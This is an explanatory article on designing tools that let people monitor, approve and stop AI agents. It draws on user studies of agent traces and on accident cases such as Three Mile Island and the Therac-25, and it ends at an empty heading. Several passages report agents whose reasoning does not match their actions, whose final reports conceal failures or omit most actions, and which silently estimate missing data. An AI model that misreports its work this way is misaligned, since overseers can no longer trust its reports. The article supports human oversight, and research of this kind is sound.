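# Human-centred design of AI oversight tools: visibility, feedback and user control

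## What does human-centred design ask of an AI oversight tool?

An AI oversight tool is software that a person uses to monitor, approve, correct or stop an AI system in use. Some of these AI systems advise on decisions about people, such as which applicants a university should admit. Others are AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands or sending messages. Human-centred design, for which ISO 9241-210 sets out a process, starts with the people who will use a product and works out what they need to know and do. Unlike most software users, the person using an oversight tool is there as a safeguard, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The software limits how well this safeguard works, because the person depends on it to see what the AI system is doing and to intervene.

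Suppose an employee in a purchasing department has told an agent to handle a supplier's questions about a contract. A few minutes later, a box appears on her screen. The agent proposes to email a spreadsheet to an outside address, and she can click Allow or Deny.

To answer well, she needs to see what is in the spreadsheet, not just its name, including the second sheet with her colleagues' salaries, if there is one. She also needs to see the whole address and some sign that it belongs to the supplier. It would help to know why the agent picked this file over the others in the folder. After she clicks, the tool should show her whether the message was sent and with which attachment. She also needs more than two buttons if the right answer is to send only the first sheet.

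*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, gives a longer list of what a person in her position must be able to do: inspect the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause the run, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. The review calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after taking an irreversible step.

### The tools and the people around them

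The box on the employee's screen is an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. It is one of several kinds of oversight tool.

| Oversight tool | What it offers | In the case of the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | A standing view of what one or more systems are doing | The supplier task, waiting for an answer |
| Action log or trace | A record of the agent's steps; a trace adds the reasons that the agent gives for them | The folders that the agent opened before it picked the file |
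| Approval prompt | A choice before one action runs | Allow or refuse the email |
| Alert | A signal that something may be wrong | A warning that the file contains personal data |
| Override | A way to reject or replace the system's output | A different file, or a reply in the employee's own words |
| Stop control | A way to pause or end the run | A halt before the agent writes to anyone else |

Products combine these approaches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international report with more than 100 contributors, describes an OpenAI agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, has a "watch mode" that requires a person to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, lets a user approve, edit or reject a proposed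 step, so the employee could have edited it.

The operator is the person who uses an oversight tool and may intervene. Other people have different needs. The developer builds the system and decides much of what a tool can display. An auditor examines the records later, wants them complete, and may have no power to stop anything. Affected people are those the system makes decisions about or affects through its actions, such as the colleagues whose salaries are on the second sheet. They usually cannot see the tool.

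In the spreadsheet case, the operator is also the user, who wants to finish dealing with the supplier. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) focus on this double role, in which a person has to pursue her own goal through the agent while also doubting it. They divide the duty of helping her between developers, who shape the interface, and deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work and set the training, breaks and targets. Interface design cannot make up for a manager who judges operators by their approvals per hour.

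Affected people need things that a better screen does not provide. The review *World-Acting Systems* (short title) lists notice, a way to contest the outcome, and an institution that answers for it. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, puts visibility and feedback first in his list of design rules and extends visibility to how outcomes affect people outside the system. This matters because an operator can hardly protect her colleagues if she cannot see that a file concerns them.

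### A cycle of acting and checking

The psychology of ordinary machines provides a vocabulary for describing what an operator needs. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, starts from the mismatch between people's goals, which they hold in their own terms, and a machine's physical controls and states. His refrigerator had two dials, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food". Each dial affected both compartments, probably because they shared a single cooling mechanism, and the temperature took 24 hours to settle, by which time he had forgotten what he had changed.

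Norman breaks an action into seven stages. A person establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it. She then perceives the state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. To act, she has to cross the gulf of execution, which is the effort needed to find out how to make the system do what she wants. To evaluate the result, she has to cross the gulf of evaluation, which is the effort needed to work out the system's state from the display. Norman offers the stages as an approximation, since real activity skips some and repeats others.

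Visibility, feedback and control each support a part of this cycle. Visibility means that the display shows the information an operator needs, so it supports perception. Legibility means that she also understands that information well enough to judge and act. Feedback is information about the effect of an action, whether hers or the system's, and without it she has nothing to evaluate. Controls belong to the outward half of the cycle, where she turns an intention into an action such as a click.

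An employee can see the word "Sent" and still not know whether the email did what they intended. Norman calls this the problem of level. Intentions and outcomes both exist at several levels. The email may have reached the supplier without answering their question, and it may also have disclosed the salaries.

Norman also notes that the cycle runs differently for someone who monitors a process. She forms a goal only after she notices a drifting indicator or an alarm and diagnoses the trouble. Later she must check whether her response worked and whether the diagnosis was right. For much of oversight, then, the gulf of evaluation comes first, and good controls are of little use to an operator who has not noticed that she needs them. But he warns that extra material on the screen, meant to help evaluation, can distract a person from deciding what to do.

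In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on law, philosophy, psychology and computer science and reach a similar division. They define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. On their account, the overseer can reliably reduce risk only if she has enough causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly.

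Causal power and knowledge are not quite the same as Norman's two gulfs, though they may look similar. An operator whose stop button works but sits three menus deep has causal power, yet she still faces a wide gulf of execution. If the button is large and red but not connected to anything, the gulf looks narrow even though she has no causal power. Sterz and colleagues count malfunctioning stop buttons among "pseudo-options", and such a button might well pass a usability test that covered only the screen.

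### What the usability rules cover

Designers often work from shorter rules. The ten usability heuristics of the researcher Jakob Nielsen are among the most widely used. His first list, from 1989, began as a way to classify problems when grading student exercises. In *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics*, Nielsen (2024) explains that he revised it in 1994 using 249 usability problems from 11 development projects and 101 usability principles from the literature. He recorded how well each principle explained each problem, then used a statistical method for grouping related variables to reduce the results to ten factors. These explained most of the problems, though by no means all. He calls the heuristics rough rules of thumb and accepts that they sometimes conflict.

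Three of them bear directly on oversight. In the summary of Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob’s Ten Usability Heuristics*, they come to this:

- Visibility of system status: the design keeps people informed about what is going on, through appropriate and timely feedback.
- User control and freedom: people often act by mistake, and they need a clearly marked "emergency exit" from a state they did not want.
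- Help with recognising, diagnosing and recovering from errors: messages use plain language without error codes, indicate the problem precisely and suggest a solution.

All three apply to the employee's prompt, but each has limits there. The rule about status depends on the displayed status being true. The emergency exit is meant for users' own mistakes. Here, though, the agent made the mistake, and a delivered email cannot be undone. An error message such as "Sending failed" would leave her unsure whether the supplier received nothing or received the text without the attachment, and whether the agent is about to try again by another route.

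Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) adapted this tradition to AI in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* because AI features break some of the older rules. Designers cannot promise consistency when the same input produces different results over time, and errors are too common to prevent reliably. The researchers condensed 168 candidate recommendations into 18 guidelines, which 49 design practitioners tried out on 20 products. Several suit an oversight tool well: the system should make clear how often it may make mistakes, make correction easy, and make clear why it did what it did.

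The guidelines, however, date from an earlier stage of the technology. They dealt with products such as music recommenders, autocomplete and navigation apps, where a person accepts or ignores a suggestion and mostly bears the result herself. One guideline is to make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss, as with a shopping feature that sits low on the page and is easy to scroll past. Being easy to scroll past would be a defect in an alert about a spreadsheet full of salaries.

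### Why a pleasant tool can fail at oversight

Norman illustrates his stages with someone who reformats a letter and prints it to check the result. She knows what to look for because she made the changes, whereas the operator of an agent has to evaluate an action she did not choose. The operator may not know which alternatives the agent did not take, and she has to reconstruct the reason for the action before she can evaluate it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the material she has to work from, which consists of reasoning, plans, and calls to other software with the details passed along in them. It is dense and long, and it arrives faster than she can read it.

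Most of what an operator checks will be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Someone editing her own letter notices her mistakes and wants to fix them, but an operator may approve harmless emails for weeks and must still catch the harmful one. Sterz and colleagues imagine a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal mind wanders. She has the knowledge and power the work requires, but has lost the self-control to keep her mind on it.

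An agent can also describe its own work wrongly. Mitchell and colleagues point to reasoning that does not reflect what drove an agent's actions and to reports that conceal failures. An oversight tool therefore has to keep the system state, meaning what is true of the system and its surroundings now, separate from what the agent has reported. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent. For the employee, confirmation that the email went to the supplier should come from the mail server rather than from the agent's own report.

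If the salary sheet goes out, the employee loses little, but her colleagues are harmed, and they never saw the prompt. In ordinary product design, many flaws get fixed because the users who suffer from them complain. Here, the colleagues may not learn for months, if ever, that they have something to complain about.

A satisfied operator is therefore weak evidence of good oversight. Norman's chapter names "systems that are pleasant to use" as one of its two main goals, ahead of efficiency, ease or power. That seems right for a word processor, but the employee might also like an approval prompt with a reassuring summary and one large green button, and use it to clear her queue in a minute and send the salaries without checking them. Mitchell and colleagues fear something worse, that developers who treat approvals as a sign of success will end up training agents to produce confident summaries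 and plans that are easy to skim. They present this as a potential loop and have not measured it.

The tool can still be pleasant to use. Norman's idea of pleasure included understanding and control, and he warned in the same chapter that too much automation turns the user into a passive observer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study of what domain experts want from such interfaces, likewise argues that they should support engagement and a sense of agency along with accurate monitoring. Comfort helps a person keep at a tedious job, but it cannot be used to judge whether she is doing it.

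### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

What the operator needs from the screen also depends on when she gets involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when there are exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance afterwards.

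Approving each action gives the tightest control but is slow, and as the volume grows it tends towards rubber-stamping. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, calls this ceremonial review, meaning formal sign-off without real questioning of the evidence. Monitoring keeps the work moving, but it depends on the operator's vigilance and on a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Reviewing actions afterwards can handle large volumes but finds individual harms late. It also requires a record of what the agent did, not just what it predicted or recommended.

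What the employee can catch depends on when she has to give approval. If she had approved only a plan, "send the supplier the contract figures", the plan would not have shown her the second sheet. If she had to approve every file the agent opened, she might have missed the one email that mattered among hundreds of harmless requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes both points and concludes that having an approval button proves little.

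A person in the loop is at least a natural arrangement for a system that advises on decisions about people, since an admissions officer, for example, has to decide each application anyway. The arrangement is harder to apply to agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent works through a long task. That is a little too strong, since an operator can approve five steps and can even click through five hundred, but she cannot give all five hundred her attention.

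An oversight tool should combine the modes according to the stakes, especially whether anyone can undo the action. The agent could read files in the contract folder without asking and leave a log for later review. If it suddenly starts going through the personnel folder, the tool should raise an alert. The email to an outside address should wait for the employee's answer, because a review next week could show whose salaries had leaked but could not get the spreadsheet back.

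## How can a tool show what an AI system is doing?

When an automatic system fails and its operators react too late, Norman (1989) blames poor feedback, though people often blame the designers for automating too much. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, he argues that the machine copes well under normal conditions but gives its operators little sign of how hard it is working. When conditions exceed what it can handle, they have to take over a situation they have not been following.

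He drew the cases in the 1990 paper from aviation. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated to keep the plane from swinging to the right, until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

The autopilot on another airliner compensated just as quietly for a fuel leak. The second officer noticed that one tank was losing fuel although all three engines were drawing on a different one. He mentioned this, though he could not explain it. The captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window, and then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the plane tended to roll because the leak had put it about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

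An autopilot of that kind moves the same wheel that the pilots use, so the wheel had been turning slowly in plain view of the crew. Norman later joined an informal rerun of the leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the accident report. The wheel's position was visible but very hard to recognise as a sign of trouble.

Norman then imagines that the captain hands the controls to the first officer rather than to the autopilot. A human pilot who had to keep holding the wheel over would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain gives up the same amount of control in both cases, so Norman concludes that the harm comes from the autopilot giving no such warning.

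A 1979 crash on Cape Cod suggests that poor feedback can be dangerous even without automation. The first officer called out that the approach was too low, and the captain did not answer. He may already have been dead from a heart attack, but he rarely answered anyway, so his silence did not alert the first officer. An agent's display has the same weakness if it looks identical whether the work is going well or the agent has started to improvise.

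Designers understandably leave such feedback out, because the machine works without it and the job looks finished once the device does what was requested. Norman wanted continual, unobtrusive information, closer to cockpit conversation than to an alarm that sounds whenever one reading crosses a threshold. He thought a competent programmer could write a warning for any known problem, but that nobody knew how to cover the next, slightly different one. His cases show how silent compensation can end in disaster, but not how often it does, since he picked accidents. He also grants that accident rates fell as automation spread.

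With language models, an agent can now produce a running commentary on almost everything it does, but the commentary may be inaccurate, and users may not be able to find the important parts.

### Commands, reports and measurements

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened correctly but stuck open when the pressure fell. The operators had a light for this valve on their panel. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping.

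The plant had added the light to provide feedback after the valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not the valve's position. Coolant escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, a high water-level reading made the operators fear that the system was filling up, so they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left it running, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open.

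The light was only one reason the operators missed the leak. Their training had not prepared them, more than 100 alarms went off early on, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The pipe behind the valve was hot, which might have revealed the leak, but it had been hot for weeks. Still, a reading of the valve's actual position would have answered the most important question, which was whether the valve was closed.

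An oversight tool has to keep the system's state separate from both commands and the agent's reports. Where possible, it should show measured state, meaning what an instrument or an independent system has found to be true.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe the same mistake on a much smaller scale in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They watched people use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface to an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, ordering a pizza, had the agent add garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that three items had gone into the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. A tool could have prevented the error by reading the cart's contents from the page after the last click and displaying them next to the log.

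Summaries also leave a lot out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs that the surrounding software had recorded automatically. Across 5,851 sessions by real developers, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the types of action in the log recovered roughly a fifth of them.

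The first of these figures makes the reports look a little worse than they are, because the method matches each claim to at most one action. The sentence "I updated the settings files" counts once even if it covers ten edits. A summary also has to leave most things out. The more worrying result for an operator is that neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction, so she could not have used a report's coverage as a hint that something had gone wrong.

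Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further the agent's actions departed from its stated plan, the more the reports resembled that plan. They cannot say how many claims in the reports were false, because the language model they used to judge the claims was unreliable. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they found that it had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader rejected.

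A tool can accurately measure the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks missed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the silent faults and were still highly confident. In those cases the checks had passed because they did not test the broken part. "The project's existing tests passed" is therefore a better label than "Working", because the operator can then ask what the tests cover.

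A model's written reasoning is not a dependable record of its state either, and a tool should present it as the model's account.

### Three studies of one agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors using a trace. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Magentic-UI's trace, which is typical of current products, lists the planned steps, describes each action in text, and summarises a group of actions when the user collapses it. Screenshots accompany the text, and a live view shows the browser while the agent works. The trace ends with a final answer and a summary of the process.

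In the first study, 12 people ran three tasks at the same time. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors and left out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

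These results reflect the combined performance of the person and the agent, since participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. In most of the failed recipe runs, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, although the section's heading was on the screen.

The aquarium task resembles Norman's autopilot. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants spotted this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website.

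Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways to condense it. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each design to judge finished runs.

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The Citation design was a short written justification with underlined phrases. Clicking a phrase opened the screenshot that supported it.
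- The Specification left the process aside. It listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with ticks, and then the assumptions that the agent had made.

Each participant saw two wrong answers and one right answer per design, and could reply "yes", "no" or "insufficient information". The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as correct for some tasks.

| Design | Correct judgement when the answer was wrong | Correct judgement when the answer was right | Average time per task |
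|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The first column of percentages fits 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst designs differ by six judgements. Each design also had its own tasks, and some may have been harder. The reasons participants gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart can give this impression even when the agent carried out a step badly, because the sequence of steps still looks sensible. Some participants felt lost with the Specification because it didn't show the process, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other designs.

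In the third study, the researchers combined the two. The new interface kept the full trace and added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text, screenshot and website. A green tick meant that a requirement was met, a yellow question mark that its status was unknown, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with an interface close to the original. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

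Users found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. When they missed an error, they were more confident that they were right.

The published averages imply that participants caught no more wrong answers with the new interface than with the old one (13 of 24 in each case). The small gain in accuracy comes from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old interface. This gain matters less for oversight, where missing a bad action is usually worse than querying a good one.

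The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. The tick repeated the agent's own report in a more official-looking form, much as the light at Three Mile Island did.

### What twelve people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their comparisons as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the usual spread among the results. To calculate it, one subtracts one average from the other, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a small correction for sample size. Participants who caught an error took 270.8 seconds on average with the old interface and 229.6 with the new one, and the standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds:

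(229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65

The minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These labels describe only size, and a large effect found in a tiny sample can disappear when someone repeats the study.

| Outcome | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when the participant caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
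| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when the participant missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For time, it includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. "Barely changed" fairly describes the study's result, but the design may still help or harm.

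The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The researchers looked at several subsets of answers, and with many comparisons, one is fairly likely to stand out by chance. The calculation for these subsets also treats every answer as if it came from a different person, although each participant gave several, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the table shows. Participants also had a browser and a few quiet minutes, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. People who check an agent's work between meetings might therefore do worse with both.

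Small studies are much better at finding what can go wrong than at measuring how often it does, which takes larger samples. One participant who believes a log about a shopping cart is enough to show that the failure occurs, and the explanations about a "reasonable" process suggest why. The rise in confidence is a hazard worth testing for, particularly because a company that measured only speed and satisfaction would have considered this interface a success.

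### What a trace should offer

Researchers who study control rooms and cockpits use the term "situation awareness" for an operator's grasp of what is going on. They commonly divide it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. An operator can manage one step without the next. During the fuel leak, the second officer saw the gauge falling but did not understand what it meant. The crew could project how the flight would go only after the captain had connected the gauge with the wheel.

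*Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) makes support for situation awareness one of its main principles for the control rooms of Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory. In its analysis, a shift operator first learns the current state of the system, then monitors the beam, identifies the equipment behind a problem, diagnoses what needs to change, and acts. An oversight tool that shows only an AI agent's latest action supports very little of this work.

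An agent's trace could cover the three levels as follows. The examples come from the aquarium task, with a few details added for illustration.

| The operator has to | The trace should show | For the aquarium passes |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The current action | The agent is on the ticket page, looking for the youth price |
| | Sources | Which prices come from the aquarium's own site and which from elsewhere |
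| | Things looked for and not found | The agent found no youth price |
| Understand | The goal, as the agent has interpreted it | Compare annual passes with day tickets for two adults and two children over four visits |
| | Assumptions | The family lives outside Washington state, and every visit costs the same |
| Project | The plan, with the remaining steps and any changes | Add up the tickets, then compare the total with the passes |
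| | Uncertainty, and what depends on it | The saving rests on an estimated price and would change if the family went at weekends |

The division is loose, since an assumption about residency also affects what the agent will do next, but it helps explain why the entries for assumptions and missing information are valuable. An ordinary log records what an agent did, but it doesn't draw attention to the price that the agent failed to find or the tick box for residents that it left alone. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. They also wanted to know when the agent had not found something, which sources it had relied on, and what had changed when it revised its plan.

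These are mostly preferences, though, and people in the third study had many of these things but did not catch more errors. They tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss faults elsewhere. Displaying assumptions might help more if the tool put them where the operator has to read them. In the aquarium task, it could print "assuming non-resident prices" beside the final figure.

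Some assumptions are important enough for the agent to ask about while it is working. Participants liked such questions and preferred to get them in one interruption. Asking about every choice would soon exhaust users, so the tool needs a threshold, and a sensible one is whether a different answer would change the result. By that test, the agent should ask about the residents' discount but usually not about the order in which it opens two web pages.

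### How much detail

An error is easy to miss among hundreds of harmless lines in a full list of actions, but a summary may leave it out. To avoid having to choose between the two, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed *MUSE*, a second AI agent that monitors a first one as it performs data science tasks such as cleaning data and training models. MUSE turns the raw log into descriptions at five levels of detail, from an overview of the workflow to the code and its output, and the user moves between them with a slider. It also checks for suspicious steps while the first agent is working and attaches a warning to the relevant stage.

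The design was based on interviews with seven data scientists. They said they could see plenty of code but could not tell whether the system was cleaning data or training a model. Several read the intermediate steps only when a result looked wrong. They wanted to judge whether the whole workflow made sense, so seeing more of the log would not have helped them much.

MUSE is fairly similar to Norman's first officer, who remarks on a problem before it becomes an emergency. In a study of 15 people split into three groups, those who used MUSE finished their tasks in 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% faster than the other two groups. They also felt more confident in the results. With so few people in each group, the 9% difference could easily be chance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found greater speed and confidence with a new interface, but it did not increase the number of errors caught.

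Chen and colleagues divide the log into stages using markers that the first agent emits when it finishes each one. If the agent emits a marker too early, the overview will presumably show an unfinished stage as complete. The code and its outputs are still available at the lowest level, which is a good reason to link every line of a summary to the evidence beneath it. A warning from a second model deserves the same caution as any other automated alert, since an absence of warnings may only mean that the second model also missed the problem.

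Different people also need different amounts of detail. Hill and colleagues advise designers to meet operators' needs first and to serve engineers and other experts through separate tools or optional layers. An agent's trace could likewise show every tool call in an optional panel, so that developers can open it and operators don't have to scroll past it.

### Confidence scores

A tool might also display how sure the system is, such as with a percentage beside each answer. This would follow a guideline from Amershi and colleagues that a system should make clear how often it may make mistakes. The third Magentic-UI study did not test such a score, but one participant wanted one, saying that the check mark made the system look "100% confident".

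A confidence percentage is useful only if someone has checked it against actual results. About 80 of every 100 answers marked 80% should be right, on the kind of task the operator is doing. Without that check, a percentage the model produces about itself is another unverified output, and its precision may lead operators to trust it more than they should.

Even a well-tested score gives the operator little guidance on what to check. If the aquarium answer came with "80%", she would know that it might be wrong but not that she should look up the youth price. A note such as "Youth price not found; estimated from other tickets" would identify the problem. One participant in the second study preferred the Specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other designs gave an impression of confidence when, in this participant's view, "there really wasn't any".

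The yellow question mark in the later interface was a reasonable attempt to show doubt without a number, because it separated "unknown" from "contradicted". A tool could also distinguish requirements that an independent check has confirmed from those that only the agent reports as met, and the two should not share a green tick. When a system sorts many similar cases, a tested score may still be useful, since it can help an operator decide which cases to read first.

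### Waiting, leaving and coming back

Operators often look away from the screen while an agent works, because it may take anything from a few seconds to an hour. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily about waits that mostly last a few minutes. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But watching felt like wasted time, and the trace was hard to follow. Eleven had switched to other work during a wait, and seven had turned to their phones or social media. Some stayed away longer than they had intended.

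The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the main one. It reads the agent's run as it happens and lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, along with ideas worth exploring. The user can ask it questions without disturbing the agent. In a test, 16 people used it while making a web application and a video. They switched away less and noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how a suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were the most tiring.

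Norman worried that displays would annoy people with constant feedback, and the interviews support him. Interviewees wanted help that was quiet, infrequent and easy to ignore. One told Pu and colleagues that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system". A tool should therefore let its operator leave, as long as it alerts her when she is needed and makes it easy to catch up.

Operators who have looked away find it hard to catch up by reading a trace of every action from first to last. A participant in the first Magentic-UI study said that if they missed the moment, it was "hard for me to go back". Operators are likely to read the agent's closing report instead, but it may omit most of what happened. A better screen for returning operators would first show the measured state of whatever the agent was working on, then list what had changed since they last looked, including changes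 to the plan and any assumptions the agent had made.

The screen should also list every irreversible action, whether or not it appears in the agent's report. This list can be short. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched their pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to read them all.

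## What should an error message tell its reader?

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, prepared to treat a man's back with an electron beam. Out of habit she typed "x" for X-ray, then noticed the mistake and changed it to "e". The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on. The machine soon stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. A sheet on the side of the machine listed the code as "dose input 2", the only explanation the centre had. A technician from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited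 (AECL), later testified that the code meant a dose either too high or too low.

According to the screen, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and she pressed "P", the single key needed to resume after a pause. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam came on again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months after the accident. Simulations later suggested that he had received a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180.

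### The fault and the message

The overdose came from a software fault. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. Leveson and Turner explain that if the operator changed the beam type and finished editing within that time, one part of the program registered the change and another did not. The machine could then fire with some parts set for X-rays and others for electrons. Practised operators were more likely to trigger the fault because they typed quickly.

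The first exposure had therefore happened before any message appeared, but the message affected what people did next. The operator fired again. The centre's physicist, who did not understand the code either, found the calibration normal, and the staff treated other patients for the rest of the day. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction, and "Malfunction 54" appeared again after a second patient had received a fatal overdose. A warning in March that the first man might have had far too much radiation could have spared him the second exposure, and might have led the staff to keep the machine switched off.

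Better wording alone could also have made things worse. The reading of 6 units was badly wrong, probably because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments measuring it. If AECL had replaced the code with "Dose too low: 6 of 202 units delivered", the clearer message would have given the operator even more reason to press "P".

Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue" and consider the missing hardware protection more important. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but separate circuits kept its beam from turning on. At a teaching hospital in Chicago, the fault only blew fuses whenever new students practised on the machine.

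That seems a fair judgement of the cause, but regulators also had good reason to demand changes to the messages and the key. In an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, an operator had resumed treatment four times while the display showed "no dose". The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. Leveson and Turner report that Canada's regulator then asked AECL to make such malfunctions end the treatment, but AECL only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. Operators had grown used to the stops, which at one clinic averaged 40 on some days. After the Tyler deaths, the US regulator pressed for clearer warnings, and AECL agreed to write meaningful messages and to suspend treatment after a dose malfunction.

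### The parts of an informative message

A bare error message, such as "Malfunction 54", reports a failure or refusal but not what happened, why, or what to do next. A fuller message has up to seven parts, which might have read as follows for the operator in Tyler.

| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| What happened | The machine stopped the beam because the dose reading was wrong |
| To what | This patient's electron treatment, upper back |
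| State now | The beam is off and the treatment is incomplete |
| Likely cause | Not established |
| What is unknown | How much radiation the patient received; the reading of 6 units may be false |
| What the reader can do | Do not resume; go to the patient |
| Whom to ask | The hospital physicist, then AECL's emergency line |

The most useful part of the message is the statement that the dose is unknown, because it stops the operator from relying on the number beside it. In an emergency, the instruction not to resume should come first, in large type. Separating the likely cause from what is unknown also helps, because readers can mistake a confidently worded guess for a finding.

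According to a checklist by German UPA (2024), an association of usability professionals, an error message should convey what users can do to solve the problem and repeat the data they entered, so that they can see how the system interpreted it. The repeated value has to come from the part of the system that will act on it. On the Therac-25, the screen displayed the corrected "e" while part of the program was still working from the "x", so a message that copied the screen would only have confirmed the operator's mistaken belief.

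### What compiler messages taught

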